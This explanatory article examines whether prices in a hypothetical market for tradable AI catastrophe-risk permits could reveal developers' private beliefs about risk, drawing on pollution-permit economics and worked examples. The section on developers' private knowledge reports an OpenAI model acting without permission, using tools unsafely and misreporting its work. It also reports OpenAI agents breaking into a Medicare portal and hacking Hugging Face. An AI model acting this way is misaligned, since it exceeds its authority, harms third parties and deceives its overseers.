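# Permit prices as a signal of AI developers' private beliefs about catastrophic risk

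## What a catastrophe-probability permit is and why its price might be informative

A catastrophe-probability permit is a tradable right to create a stated amount of officially assessed probability of a defined catastrophe. The idea comes from cap-and-trade schemes for pollution, in which a government caps the total amount of a pollutant, issues permits that add up to the cap, and lets polluters trade them. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to companies that find cutting expensive. The European Union opened a carbon market of this kind in 2005. In a market for AI risk, the companies that train the most advanced AI systems would trade permits for small probabilities of catastrophe, much as power stations trade permits for tonnes of carbon dioxide.

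Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic know things that outsiders do not about their own systems and how worried they are. If that worry affected the price of permits, a regulator or a journalist could learn about it by watching the market. But the price might equally depend only on how much it costs to make AI safer. No regulator is known to run a market of this kind, so any claim about how its price would behave is an inference from existing markets in pollution permits, predictions, bank risk and insurance.

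### How the instrument would work

The regulator first has to define the event it is capping. A draft bill that Anthropic has been promoting in Congress offers one possible definition. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico, the government could block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) considers a far larger event, an irreversible takeover by AI, and acknowledges that it is hard to say when one has occurred. An early marker would be a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one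 would be a billion deaths. Permits for these two events would cover different risks, so we shouldn't expect them to trade at the same price.

An assessor then assigns each developer a number, its assessed risk. AI Futures Project suggests using several independent assessors with the same access to a company that its employees have. Each would estimate the risk of the company's operations over a specific future period, and the official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. Anthropic's bill has a looser version of this role, an evaluator that registers with the Department of Commerce. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as the payment does not affect the evaluator's independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

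Each permit here covers one risk unit, which is a one-in-a-million assessed chance of the catastrophe in a year. The cap is the number of permits the regulator issues. A cap of 100 permits allows a total assessed chance of 100 in a million a year, or one in 10,000.

Suppose three developers have assessed risks of 30, 50 and 60 units, and each must surrender that many permits to the regulator at the end of the year. Together they need 140 permits, but only 100 exist, so they must cut their assessed risk by 40 units. They do this by abatement, which means anything they do or forgo to lower their assessed risk, such as monitoring a model more closely, delaying a training run or narrowing a release. It does not matter which developers abate. If the third developer can cut all 40 units more cheaply than the other two, it will, and the others will buy the permits they need. *Towards a Systematic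 Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) applies the same logic to two data centres, one of which buys permits because they cost less than new equipment and less than the fine for going without. A developer will not pay more for a permit than the fine for lacking one. The market-clearing price is the one at which developers want to hold exactly the 100 permits that exist.

The scheme adds developers' probabilities together, which overstates their combined risk. If two developers each independently have a probability $p$ of causing the catastrophe, the probability that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^2$, slightly less than $2p$. At 50 units each, the difference is a negligible few thousandths of a unit, but it becomes serious at larger risks. A commenter on *Risk Contracts*, a LessWrong post from about 2016 that proposed tradable budgets of world-ending probability, pointed out that adding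 the risks of seven rounds of Russian roulette gives seven sixths, while the player's actual chance of dying is about 72%.

The risk limits now under discussion for AI are large enough that adding probabilities noticeably overstates the total. AI Futures Project uses a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month as an example. Three companies at that limit for eighteen months would create a total risk of 54% by addition, but about 42% by the correct formula. A 1% risk takes 10,000 permits, so a single company could use 100 times as many permits in a month as the cap of 100 allows the whole industry in a year. The group itself calls the 1% figure enormously high and compares it with the American aviation regulator's ceiling of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure.

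### Assessed risk and private risk belief

The number of permits a developer owes depends on its assessed risk, which may be quite different from its private risk belief, the probability of catastrophe that it assigns itself. Assessors might put a company at 20 units while its own engineers, who watched tests go wrong, would put it at 200. The company would still owe 20 permits. A complacent company might instead believe its true figure is 2. A chief executive, a safety team and a finance department seldom hold one opinion, so the belief that could matter for the price is that of whoever decides how many permits to hold.

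Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that "things go really, really badly" at 25 percent. It also cites a Reuters account of a draft prospectus in which Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Neither statement can be converted into a number of permits. The 25 percent isn't tied to a particular year or a particular company's systems, and companies have legal reasons to mention every danger they can think of in a prospectus. Official estimates to compare with permit prices are lacking too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published a risk report on frontier developers, but AI Futures Project notes that it contains no quantitative risk estimates. A permit price would at least be a number that people had backed with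 money.

### When a price is informative

A price $P$ is informative about an unknown $X$ when seeing $P$ should change a rational observer's estimate of $X$, meaning that the probability of $X$ given $P$ differs from the probability of $X$ without it.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that developers privately believe their systems are much riskier than the assessors think. Suppose also that permits would sell for more than $10 million each 60% of the time if developers believed this and 30% of the time if they did not. After seeing such a price, the observer should raise the probability from 1/2 to 2/3 (0.6 / 0.9). If a price that high were 60% likely either way, the observer should stay at 1/2, however alarming $10 million may look. A price can therefore reveal something about developers' beliefs while falling well short of settling what they are. How much it reveals also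 depends on what the observer already knows. Prices in the European carbon market crashed in its early years, when regulators had issued too many permits, and anyone who knew about the surplus had less reason to treat the crash as evidence about the cost of cutting emissions.

A permit price can be read in three ways. On the cost reading, it equals what developers must spend or give up to lower their assessed risk by one more unit, which economists call the marginal abatement cost. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an undated web page that sketches a trade in "trust permits" under a system-wide limit on AI risk, takes this view and expects the market price to reflect the "true cost of safety". On the belief reading, the price rises when developers privately think the danger is greater. On the mixed reading, the price can rise for either reason. If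 the price doubles from $10 million to $20 million, the cost reading implies that safety has become more expensive or that risky models have become more profitable to run, while the belief reading implies that developers think the danger has grown. On the mixed reading, an observer needs other evidence to tell which of these happened, or whether both did.

The best reason to hope that permit prices reveal developers' beliefs is an argument the economist Friedrich Hayek made in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, much of it local and short-lived, and that no planner could ever collect it, but that prices partly do. For example, when someone finds a new use for tin or a mine closes, people who know about it bid more or sell less. The price rises, and users all over the world economise on tin without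 having heard of the cause. Later economists call this information aggregation. No assessor can see everything inside every AI company, but each company would trade on what it knows, and the hope is that the permit price would combine that knowledge. Amodei has made the first half of the argument, writing that regulators often lack the information to make the right decisions about complicated economic trade-offs. He offers this as a reason why rules written early tend to misfire, and it isn't evidence that a price would do better.

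It is doubtful that Hayek's tin example carries over to permits, for two reasons. First, a manufacturer with a new use for tin makes money by buying it, so its knowledge affects the price when it acts in its own interest. But a developer that knows its model is more dangerous than the assessors believe does not owe extra permits for that reason, so it needs some other motive to buy them. Second, Hayek says it does not matter to users of tin whether a new demand or a lost supply caused the shortage, and he counts this as a merit of the system because they can respond correctly without knowing the cause. Someone who wants to learn what developers believe does need to know what caused a change in the permit price.

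### Earlier proposals

People have proposed several markets in risk, and their permits have seldom measured the same thing. The earliest was unrelated to AI. *Trading in Risk* (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi, 2007), an IBM research report, proposed replacing rigid security clearances with an internal market. To access a sensitive document, an employee would spend risk tokens equal to the probability of a leak multiplied by the damage it would do. The organisation would limit the number of tokens to its tolerance for loss, and staff would trade them for an internal currency. Because the tokens measure expected harm, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion requires as many as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million. A catastrophe-probability permit covers one defined event, so its holder cannot trade a lower probability for a larger loss in this way.

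In the IBM market, demand for tokens comes from the benefit employees expect from the documents, while a trusted security officer decides how risky each access is. The price therefore reflects the value of access, which puts it near the cost reading. Molloy and colleagues looked for hidden information in individual trading records rather than in the price. Employees would forecast their own gains from the market and lose pay in proportion to the square of the error, and someone who spent heavily on tokens but gained little would stand out as either incompetent or a spy. In a computer simulation without real data on breaches, the market delivered a better return for the risk than the traditional clearance rule, which brought more benefit but much more harm. However, the simulation kept every estimated risk within one standard deviation of the true one, so it cannot show how the market performs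 when the official assessment is badly wrong, which is the case that matters most for AI.

The LessWrong post *Risk Contracts* uses a unit closer to the permit's. Its subtitle calls it a crackpot idea, and according to its time stamps, its author wrote it in about 35 minutes. A holder might start with a budget of 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of destroying the world, subtract the risk of each action, and give part of the budget to any new intelligent agent it created. Before transferring budget, a holder would have to deduct the chance that the recipient might break the rules. In the comments, the author suggested 10⁻¹⁵ for every person alive in 2016, or roughly seven in a million for all humanity. That equals seven permits in the unit used here, although as a single stock and not a yearly issue. The scheme has no assessor. Holders subtract their own conservative estimates, so assessed risk and private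 belief are the same number, and anyone who grew more worried would have to buy more budget. The price would therefore reflect private beliefs almost by construction. The obvious flaw is that careless and dishonest holders would need the least budget.

One commenter objected that the probability of destroying the world, unlike carbon dioxide, is hard to measure, especially at the level of 10⁻¹². The author answered that upper bounds would be enough, since an engineer who knows how much each extra safety check cuts the risk can work out how many checks the budget requires. Another commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed despite low calculated risk, and warned that people who price risk with a model take less of the risk it covers and often more of the risk it doesn't. The same objection applies to permits, because a developer can save money by shifting danger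 to areas the assessors' method doesn't cover. A third complaint was that the budget should refill when the world survives. Yearly permits would do this, but a new 1 in 10,000 risk every year adds up to about 1% over a century.

More recent proposals deal with the measurement problem by capping something easier to count. Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (World Economic Forum, February 2026) proposes permits for compute, the processing power used in large training runs, because cloud providers already meter and bill it. An independent evaluation would set a multiplier for each developer's obligation, so a run that uses 100 units of compute would need 50 permits at a multiplier of 0.5 and 200 at a multiplier of 2. Safety work would save developers money under this scheme, but the permit price would follow demand for compute at least as closely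 as it followed danger. Christoph grants that "compute is not harm", and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes training compute as "only a very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk.

Other permit schemes are not tied to risk. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes rewarding efficient computation to help smaller players and the environment. In the AI Futures Project's scenario "Plan A", as described in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), governments cap the production of robots and compute and sell freely tradable permits to the highest bidder. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) discusses catastrophe bonds, which would let investors carry part of the loss from an AI disaster but would not give anyone a right to create risk.

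The closest thing to a catastrophe-probability permit in 2026 is the monthly risk limit in *How to pace the US frontier*. It has a defined catastrophe, assessors and a ceiling on probability, but no trading and therefore no price. Recent proposals for US legislation come no closer. Amodei published an outline on 30 November with five principles, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). They include mandatory risk assessments and a 60-to-90-day wait before a much stronger model may help to build its successor, but no tradable permits. The Ban Superintelligence Act, a Democratic bill, would create permits, but The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes them as licences to train advanced models, issued by a new federal department. As of December 2026, no market in assessed AI risk appears to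 operate anywhere. There is also no agreement on how much risk is acceptable, which such a market would need first. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unsolved how to define acceptable risk for these systems in a way that is meaningfully connected to harm.

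## What the price measures by default: the marginal cost of reducing risk

In the standard economic model of a permit market, the price measures the marginal cost of reducing pollution. The theory comes from Montgomery's *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs* (1972), which showed that a competitive market meets whatever pollution limit the government has chosen at the lowest total cost. Berta's *Fondements théoriques des marchés de permis négociables* describes this as the first rigorous result in favour of permit markets.

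Montgomery started from a problem in the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had shown that prices can in principle deal with pollution if each harm that one party does to another is traded as a separate commodity. But a market for the smoke that one factory blows onto one farm has only one buyer and one seller, so there is no competition to set the price. Permits avoid this problem because all polluters trade the same thing. Everyone in an AI permit market would also trade the same thing, but there might be only a handful of traders.

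### How a developer decides how much to abate

Suppose a developer has an assessed risk of $r$ units before it does anything to reduce it. It abates $a$ units at a total cost of $C(a)$, and it owes a permit for each of the remaining $r-a$ units. The regulator has given it $f$ permits for free, and permits trade at a price $P$. The developer's total cost is then

$$C(a) + P\,(r - a - f)$$

If $f$ is larger than $r-a$, the second term is negative and the developer earns money by selling its spare permits. The model assumes that the developer is a price-taker, meaning that it treats $P$ as fixed whatever it does itself, which is doubtful when a few large companies dominate trading. One more unit of abatement adds $C'(a)$, the marginal abatement cost, and saves $P$. Total cost is lowest where the two are equal:

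$$C'(a) = P$$

This holds as long as each unit costs more to cut than the one before. If a developer's last unit cost $30 million and permits sell for $50 million, it can cut another unit, sell a permit and gain almost $20 million. It keeps cutting until its marginal cost reaches the permit price. Every other developer does the same, so they all end up with the same marginal cost. The historical study *Efficiency without optimality* traces this result to the economists William Baumol and Wallace Oates, who proved it for a pollution tax in 1971, and to Montgomery, who proved it for permits a year later.

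Neither formula includes the developer's private risk belief, so that belief has no effect on how much the developer abates. The number of free permits also drops out of the condition, so a generous allocation makes a developer richer without changing its abatement. The assessed risk $r$ matters only through the market as a whole, where the price has to rise until the developers' remaining units add up to the cap.

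The developer's belief about the risk does not affect the price in this model because the model assumes that the developer does not fear the catastrophe for its own sake and does not expect the assessors to revise their figure later. If either assumption is false, the belief could affect the price.

### What abatement would cost an AI developer

A power station can emit less sulphur by paying for cleaner coal or a machine that cleans its smoke. Some abatement by AI developers would also be a direct expense, such as the staff and computing power needed to monitor a model's behaviour or protect it from theft. But when a developer delays a training run or narrows a release, most of the cost is the profit it gives up. Mynavi News reported in 2026 that Anthropic had put off training its next model by more than six weeks. Under a permit scheme, the profit lost to that delay would count as an abatement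 cost.

The permit price would therefore depend on how profitable risky systems are. Suppose a developer can cut ten units of risk by restricting a model to vetted customers, at a cost of $400 million in profit, or $40 million a unit. If demand for the model doubles, the same restriction costs $800 million, or $80 million a unit. The developer would now rather buy permits at $50 million each than restrict the model, and its extra demand would push the price up without the model becoming more dangerous or anyone believing that it had.

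Strictly speaking, the price is the cost of lowering the assessors' risk figure by one unit, so only measures that the assessors recognise would affect it. If a safety team makes a model less dangerous but the assessors give no credit for it, the developer still owes the same number of permits and the price does not change. Conversely, a cheap measure that impresses the assessors would lower the price even if it did little to reduce risk.

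### An example with three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C have assessed risks of 80, 60 and 60 units before abatement, and the cap on their combined risk is 100, so they must cut 100 units between them. A's marginal cost is $1 million times the number of units it has abated, so its tenth unit costs $10 million and its fiftieth $50 million. For B and C, the marginal cost is $2 million times the number of units each has abated.

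At a price of $P$ million, A abates $P$ units while B and C abate $P/2$ each, for a total of $2P$ units. Setting $2P$ equal to 100 gives a price of $50 million.

| Developer | Assessed risk before abatement | Units abated | Permits surrendered | Cost of abatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 30 | $1,250 million |
| B | 60 | 25 | 35 | $625 million |
| C | 60 | 25 | 35 | $625 million |
| Total | 200 | 100 | 100 | $2,500 million |

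Without trading, the regulator might have ordered each developer to halve its risk. A would then have cut 40 units, and B and C 30 each, at a total cost of $2,600 million. A's last unit would have cost $40 million and B's $60 million, so both would have gained if B had paid A to make some of B's cuts. Trading saves $100 million by letting developers make such deals until no more would benefit both sides.

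Now suppose A's engineers find a flaw and conclude that the company's systems are twice as dangerous as they had thought. The assessors do not know about the flaw and leave A's figure at 80. A's cost of abatement and the number of permits it owes have not changed, so it still abates 50 units and surrenders 30 permits, and the price stays at $50 million. By its own estimate, A may now be running 60 units of risk on 30 permits, but nobody could tell this from the market.

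If the assessors also found the flaw and raised A's figure to 160, the three developers would have to cut 180 units instead of 100, and the price would rise to $90 million. The price also rises if A's products become more profitable. If that doubled A's marginal cost of reducing risk, all three developers would have the same cost curve, and the price would rise by a third, to about $67 million, without any developer becoming more alarmed.

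A price of $50 million for a one-in-a-million chance implies $50 trillion for the whole catastrophe, because a million permits would cover a certain one. The cap and the cost curves entirely determine the $50 trillion, so it isn't the industry's estimate of how bad the catastrophe would be. Even if none of the three developers changed its opinion of the catastrophe, a cap of 150 would give a price of $25 million and an implied figure of $25 trillion, and a cap of 60 would give $70 million and $70 trillion.

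Simulations of a real pollution problem show how much such a price can vary. Hahn (1981) estimated what it would cost more than 25 kinds of polluter in Los Angeles to cut their sulphur emissions, and calculated the price at which permits would trade. A permit for a ton a day came to $4,590, in 1977 dollars, if the city met California's air quality standard while natural gas was scarce. It came to $420 if the city required no further cuts and gas was plentiful. Natural gas contains almost no sulphur, so factories that could get it needed fewer permits. His calculation did not include the harm from a ton of sulphur. Hahn also suspected that his cost estimates were too high, partly because companies were keeping some ways of cutting emissions secret from their competitors. A working market can reflect these secret methods, because a company that uses one will buy fewer permits and so affect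 the price without having to disclose the method.

A permit's price can be far lower than the harm the permit allows. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with a market in soot and dust emissions around Surat, an Indian city of about 7 million people. The experiment randomly assigned 162 of 318 coal-burning plants to the market and left the others under the ordinary rules. The regulator used the permit price as a measure of cost, concluding from low prices that cutting emissions was cheap and tightening the cap. But the market's benefits in lives saved were at least 25 times its costs, so anyone who inferred the harm of pollution from the permit price would have badly underestimated it.

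Greenstone and colleagues used all 8,433 bids that plants made to buy or sell permits to estimate a separate marginal cost curve for each plant. A regulator that saw each AI developer's bids could try the same. Under the standard model, though, it would learn more about developers' costs than the price alone shows, and nothing about their beliefs.

### Forecasts and prices for sulphur dioxide

The longest-studied permit market is the American one for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Congress created it in 1990, and from 1995 the country's 263 dirtiest large generating units needed an allowance for every ton they emitted. *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions* (Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey, 1996), a working paper published in 1998 as *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, compared the early forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from computer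 models that calculated the cheapest way for the power industry to comply.

| | Price per ton |
|---|---|
| Forecasts for 1995 to 1999 | $250 to $350 |
| First two reported trades, 1992 | $265 and $300 |
| Government auction, March 1993 | $131 |
| Government auction, March 1994 | $150 |
| Lowest price up to mid-1996 | $63 |
| Mid-1996 | about $80 |

The 1992 trades were close to the forecasts because buyers and sellers had little else to go on. In 1993 reported prices ranged from $131 to $205. By late 1994 three private firms that published allowance prices reported almost identical figures, and the government auctions of 1995 and 1996 cleared at virtually the same level. A new market in AI risk would probably go through a similar early period, when prices mostly followed whatever estimate had circulated beforehand, so observers should give those prices little weight.

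The fall in price looks like good evidence that the price measures the cost of reduction. *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998) compares the average price in 1995 and 1996, $105, with a detailed industry forecast of $273. It attributes 60% of the difference to cheap low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. Railway deregulation, which had little to do with acid rain, had made this coal affordable in the Midwest, and many plants switched to it. Another 27% came from investments that utilities could not undo, and the remaining 13% came about equally from plants that joined the scheme voluntarily and from heavier use of plants with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. With these corrections the model gives a price of $106, without any term for how harmful the utilities thought sulphur dioxide was.

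However, the sulphur market tests only part of the claim about beliefs. Every chimney had a monitor that measured emissions continuously, so a utility had no reason to think it was emitting twice the official figure. An AI developer's private estimate of risk may be far from the assessors', and sulphur prices cannot show what happens in that case.

The 27% matters when reading the price as the cost of abatement. Utilities decided in 1992 and 1993 whether to build scrubbers, when many of them expected allowances to cost roughly what the forecasts said. Once a utility had paid for a scrubber, it made sense to run it as long as the allowances it saved were worth more than the running costs. The scrubbers kept cutting emissions, so other utilities needed fewer allowances and the price fell further. According to Montero and Ellerman's figures, cutting emissions in 1995 cost an average of $267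 a ton with scrubbers and $153 a ton by switching coal. The average across all methods, including some switching that cost nothing, was $187.

The average cost of cutting a ton was thus well above the price of an allowance. In the simple model it should be below the price, because the last ton is the most expensive to cut and the price equals its cost. Schmalensee, Joskow and colleagues (1998), in *An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading*, concluded that utilities had invested too much because their expectations were mistaken, and that allowance prices "substantially understate abatement costs". The price was close to the cost of cutting one more ton with the equipment already in place, so it was a poor guide to what the utilities had spent.

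The same could happen with AI. Suppose developers build costly secure data centres because they expect permits to be expensive. If permits turn out cheap, the developers will keep using the data centres, and the low price will make safety look cheaper than it was. A belief did affect the sulphur price in this way, but it was about future allowance prices.

The utilities may also have exaggerated their costs, but this is less clear. Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2019) write in *Tell the Truth or Not?* that the Environmental Protection Agency surveyed polluters before the market opened, that the companies "over-reported (or over-estimated)" their costs, and that the price forecasts were therefore too high. They cite the published article by Joskow and colleagues as their source. But the working paper describes forecasts built from assumptions about fuel prices, electricity demand and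 equipment costs, and it gives Wyoming coal as the main reason they were wrong. An honest mistake about coal seems to explain most of the gap, although some exaggeration is possible.

Companies have reasons to misstate their costs. A high reported cost may persuade the regulator to issue more permits when they are free, and a low one may persuade it to charge less when they are not. Requate and colleagues tested this with 623 students in Malaysia, who played companies reporting how much they would emit without regulation, a figure that determined their costs in the experiment. The students overstated it when permits were free and understated it when they had to pay the full price, although the understatement nearly disappeared when two or three companies competed. An AI developer that wanted a looser cap could likewise overstate its safety costs. A market price would be harder to distort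 than a survey answer, because a developer that acted on its exaggeration would have to buy permits it did not need.

### Companies that do not trade

The price equals everyone's marginal cost only if everyone responds to it. Borri, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined this in the European carbon market in *Inefficiencies of Carbon Trading Markets*, using more than a million transaction records from 2005 to 2020. About 40% of the regulated companies made no trades in a given year. The share was close to 60% in the pilot phase from 2005 to 2007 and stayed above 35% afterwards.

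Many companies did not trade even though their free permits did not match their emissions. A quarter of the companies that did not trade received at most 75% of the permits they had to surrender that year, and another quarter received at least 37% more than they needed. Almost all the non-traders complied with the rules, so those that were short presumably used permits from other years. Some may have saved permits on purpose in response to the price, so the imbalance alone doesn't prove that a company ignored the market. Still, it is hard to believe that so many companies carefully compared their costs with the price every year.

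The permit price may differ from the marginal cost of a developer that doesn't trade. Suppose C receives 20 free permits and never trades. It has to cut 40 units, and the last one costs it $80 million. A and B hold the other 80 permits and must cut 60 units between them, which results in a price of $40 million. That price equals the marginal cost for A and B but is only half of C's. If C received 40 of the 100 permits instead of 20, its marginal cost would be $40 million and the price would be about $53 million. An observer who doesn't know which developers trade therefore can't tell whether the price is above or below the marginal costs of those that don't.

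Even companies that do trade may stop before their marginal cost equals the price, because finding a partner and agreeing a deal takes effort. *Dynamic Incentives and Permit Market Equilibrium in Cap-and-Trade Regulation* (Toyama, 2023) estimates these trading costs for American utilities from 1995 to 2003. The median cost of trading one more sulphur allowance was $32.10, when allowances sold for between $100 and $200. At a price of $150, a buyer with that trading cost would cut emissions until its last ton cost about $182, while a seller would stop at about $118. The paper also calculates that the utilities would have saved $814 million in total without trading costs. On these estimates, the price was roughly equal to most utilities' marginal cost but could differ from any one utility's by a fifth or more.

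Each AI developer would have much more at stake. In the example, A's 30 permits are worth $1.5 billion, and a company is unlikely to neglect an asset of that size, so the non-trading that Borri and colleagues found should be rarer. But a market with three traders might go months without a trade, and the latest price would then be weak evidence of anyone's current costs.

Compliance deadlines also affected European prices. During the period of the study, companies had to surrender their permits by the end of April, and many waited until that month to buy them. Net purchases in April were about ten times those of a typical month, and the price rose by more than 10% on average. Borri and colleagues estimate that buying at this predictably bad time cost companies roughly €5 billion. If AI permits fell due at the end of each year, their price might well jump every December even if developers had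 not become more worried.

At the other extreme, about 10% of companies traded more than four times as many permits as they surrendered. Borri and colleagues found that when regulated companies as a group were buying from intermediaries, the price tended to rise over the following months, and that the frequent traders accounted for all of this effect. They conclude that these companies had private information and estimate that it earned them about €8 billion. They infer this from well-timed purchases, without direct evidence of what the companies knew. The pattern explains only about 3% of the variation in returns over three months and 13% over a year. The information was presumably about the future price of permits, because a company gains nothing in this market from knowing how much damage a ton of carbon dioxide does. An AI developer's private view of its own risk would be worth trading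 on only if it helped to predict future permit prices.

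## How developers' private risk information could reach the price

A developer's private information can affect the permit price only if it changes how many permits the developer wants to hold. The standard model's assumptions rule this out, but they probably don't hold for AI developers. Developers know things that assessors may find out later, they can guess how a regulator will react, and they could face lawsuits or ruin.

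### What developers know before outsiders do

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not say which two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Outsiders had little reason to expect this, because OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra had described that model as better than an earlier one at staying within its authorised scope. The overview cited a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks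 that only the company could have run.

This knowledge could have raised or lowered a permit price. If OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, it might have expected a higher assessed risk and bought permits. Because it shelved the model, it would have needed fewer permits than planned and might have sold some. Bad news about safety can therefore reduce demand for permits if the developer responds by holding the system back.

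A developer can know about an incident for weeks before the authorities do, as OpenAI did in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November 2026. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. OpenAI told the responsible agency on 10 September, in an email to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days later.

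OpenAI knew about a break-in by its own agent at least 29 days before the government did. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. A developer with a permit account could have used such a delay to buy permits before its assessors reacted.

OpenAI may not have known about the break-in for most of the 54 days before 12 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also took a week to learn that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A market price can't reflect facts that none of the traders has discovered, so a steady permit price could just mean that the developers had not looked.

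### Whose belief counts

The person who decides how many permits to hold may not know the most about the danger. Safety researchers usually see the test results first, while a finance department would probably do the trading. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs a company called Every, describing "a lot of real concern internally right now from researchers" after the Hugging Face attack. This account is second-hand, but it illustrates a worry that traders could easily miss or dismiss.

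A developer might also keep its traders away from confidential test results, as banks separate traders from staff who advise on mergers. A regulator might even require this to make trading fair, but the price would then not reflect the information that outside observers most want.

It is also doubtful that anyone in the company has a probability to trade on. When OpenAI decided to slow the release of GPT-6 Astra, it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That judgement about a threshold is compatible with a probability of 2% or 60%. Jain's remark that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" is no easier to convert into a probability. OpenAI still planned to investigate what had made the model worse, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*,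 and a company that doesn't know why a model misbehaves can hardly estimate how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

A permit trader does not need such a number, however. It only has to forecast what assessors and regulators will do, such as whether an assessor will raise a model's figure by 20 units next year. Staff who have seen the test results and know the assessors' methods could make a reasonable guess. But a price based on such guesses might predict the assessors' decisions well without reflecting any considered view of the risk of catastrophe.

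### Expecting a reassessment

If A's engineers find a flaw that the assessors have missed, A owes no extra permits, as the one-year example with three developers showed. But A may expect the assessors to find the flaw too and raise the number of permits it owes. If the increase applies before this year's permits fall due, A should buy straight away. If it applies only next year, A gains by buying now only if the regulator allows banking, which keeps this year's permits valid. Without banking, next year's needs don't affect this year's price.

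Suppose the market runs for two years, with a cap of 100 permits each year. Cost curves are the same in both years, there is no interest, and firms can bank permits without limit. A privately thinks there is a 50% chance that the assessors will raise its figure from 80 to 100 units in the second year. B and C expect no change.

If nobody banked permits, the price would be $50 million in the first year. In the second year it would be $60 million with the reassessment and $50 million without it, so A would expect $55 million and would gain by buying permits in the first year and keeping them. Each permit A banks leaves one fewer for use in the first year, so the developers must cut one more unit in total, which raises that year's price by $0.5 million. The extra permit lowers the second year's price by the same amount. Once A has banked 5 permits, the first year's price is $52.5 million and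 A expects the same price in the second, so it has no reason to buy more.

| | Year one | Year two, A reassessed | Year two, A not reassessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assessed risk before abatement | 200 | 220 | 200 |
| Permits surrendered | 95 | 105 | 105 |
| Units abated | 105 | 115 | 95 |
| Price | $52.5 million | $57.5 million | $47.5 million |

B and C think the price will fall to $47.5 million, so they bank no permits. A's expectation alone has moved the price, because B and C have no way to bet against it. If they could sell permits for delivery next year, the price would probably settle between their view and A's. The calculation also assumes that A ignores its own effect on the price, which is hard to believe when A is the only buyer.

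If A expects no reassessment, it banks nothing and the price stays at $50 million, however worried its engineers are. In this example, the price rises by $0.25 million for each unit A expects its assessed risk to rise on average. A 50% chance of 20 more units and a 10% chance of 100 more both average 10 units, so either raises the price by $2.5 million. An observer who knew everything else about the market could work out the 10-unit average from the price, but not how dangerous A thinks its systems are.

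Good news may affect the price less than bad news does. If A thought there was a 50% chance of losing 20 units instead of gaining them, it would expect permits to be cheaper next year and would want to use some of next year's permits now. Regulators often restrict this kind of borrowing. If the regulator forbids it and nobody holds banked permits from earlier years, this year's price stays at $50 million, so it would reflect developers' private worries but not their private reassurance.

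### Expecting a change in the cap

An expected change in the cap works the same way. If developers see a 50% chance that the regulator will cut next year's cap from 100 permits to 80, they expect to have to abate 10 more units on average, and today's price again rises to $52.5 million. Here, the developers' private information is about events that would make a regulator act. For example, OpenAI's staff knew about the Medicare incident before any minister did, and the incident gave the Australian government more reason to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027, as Information Age notes.

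The US sulphur dioxide market shows that an expected rule change can move the current price. From 2004 the government was debating a stricter rule for 2010, based on new evidence that cutting emissions improved health more than it had thought. Utilities could bank allowances for later use, so the price rose years before any change was due. It fell from 2006 as the Environmental Protection Agency reconsidered the rule, which a court later struck down. A sulphur tax would have stayed the same throughout. Pizer and Prest use this history to argue that banking brings future policy into current prices (*Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, 2016).

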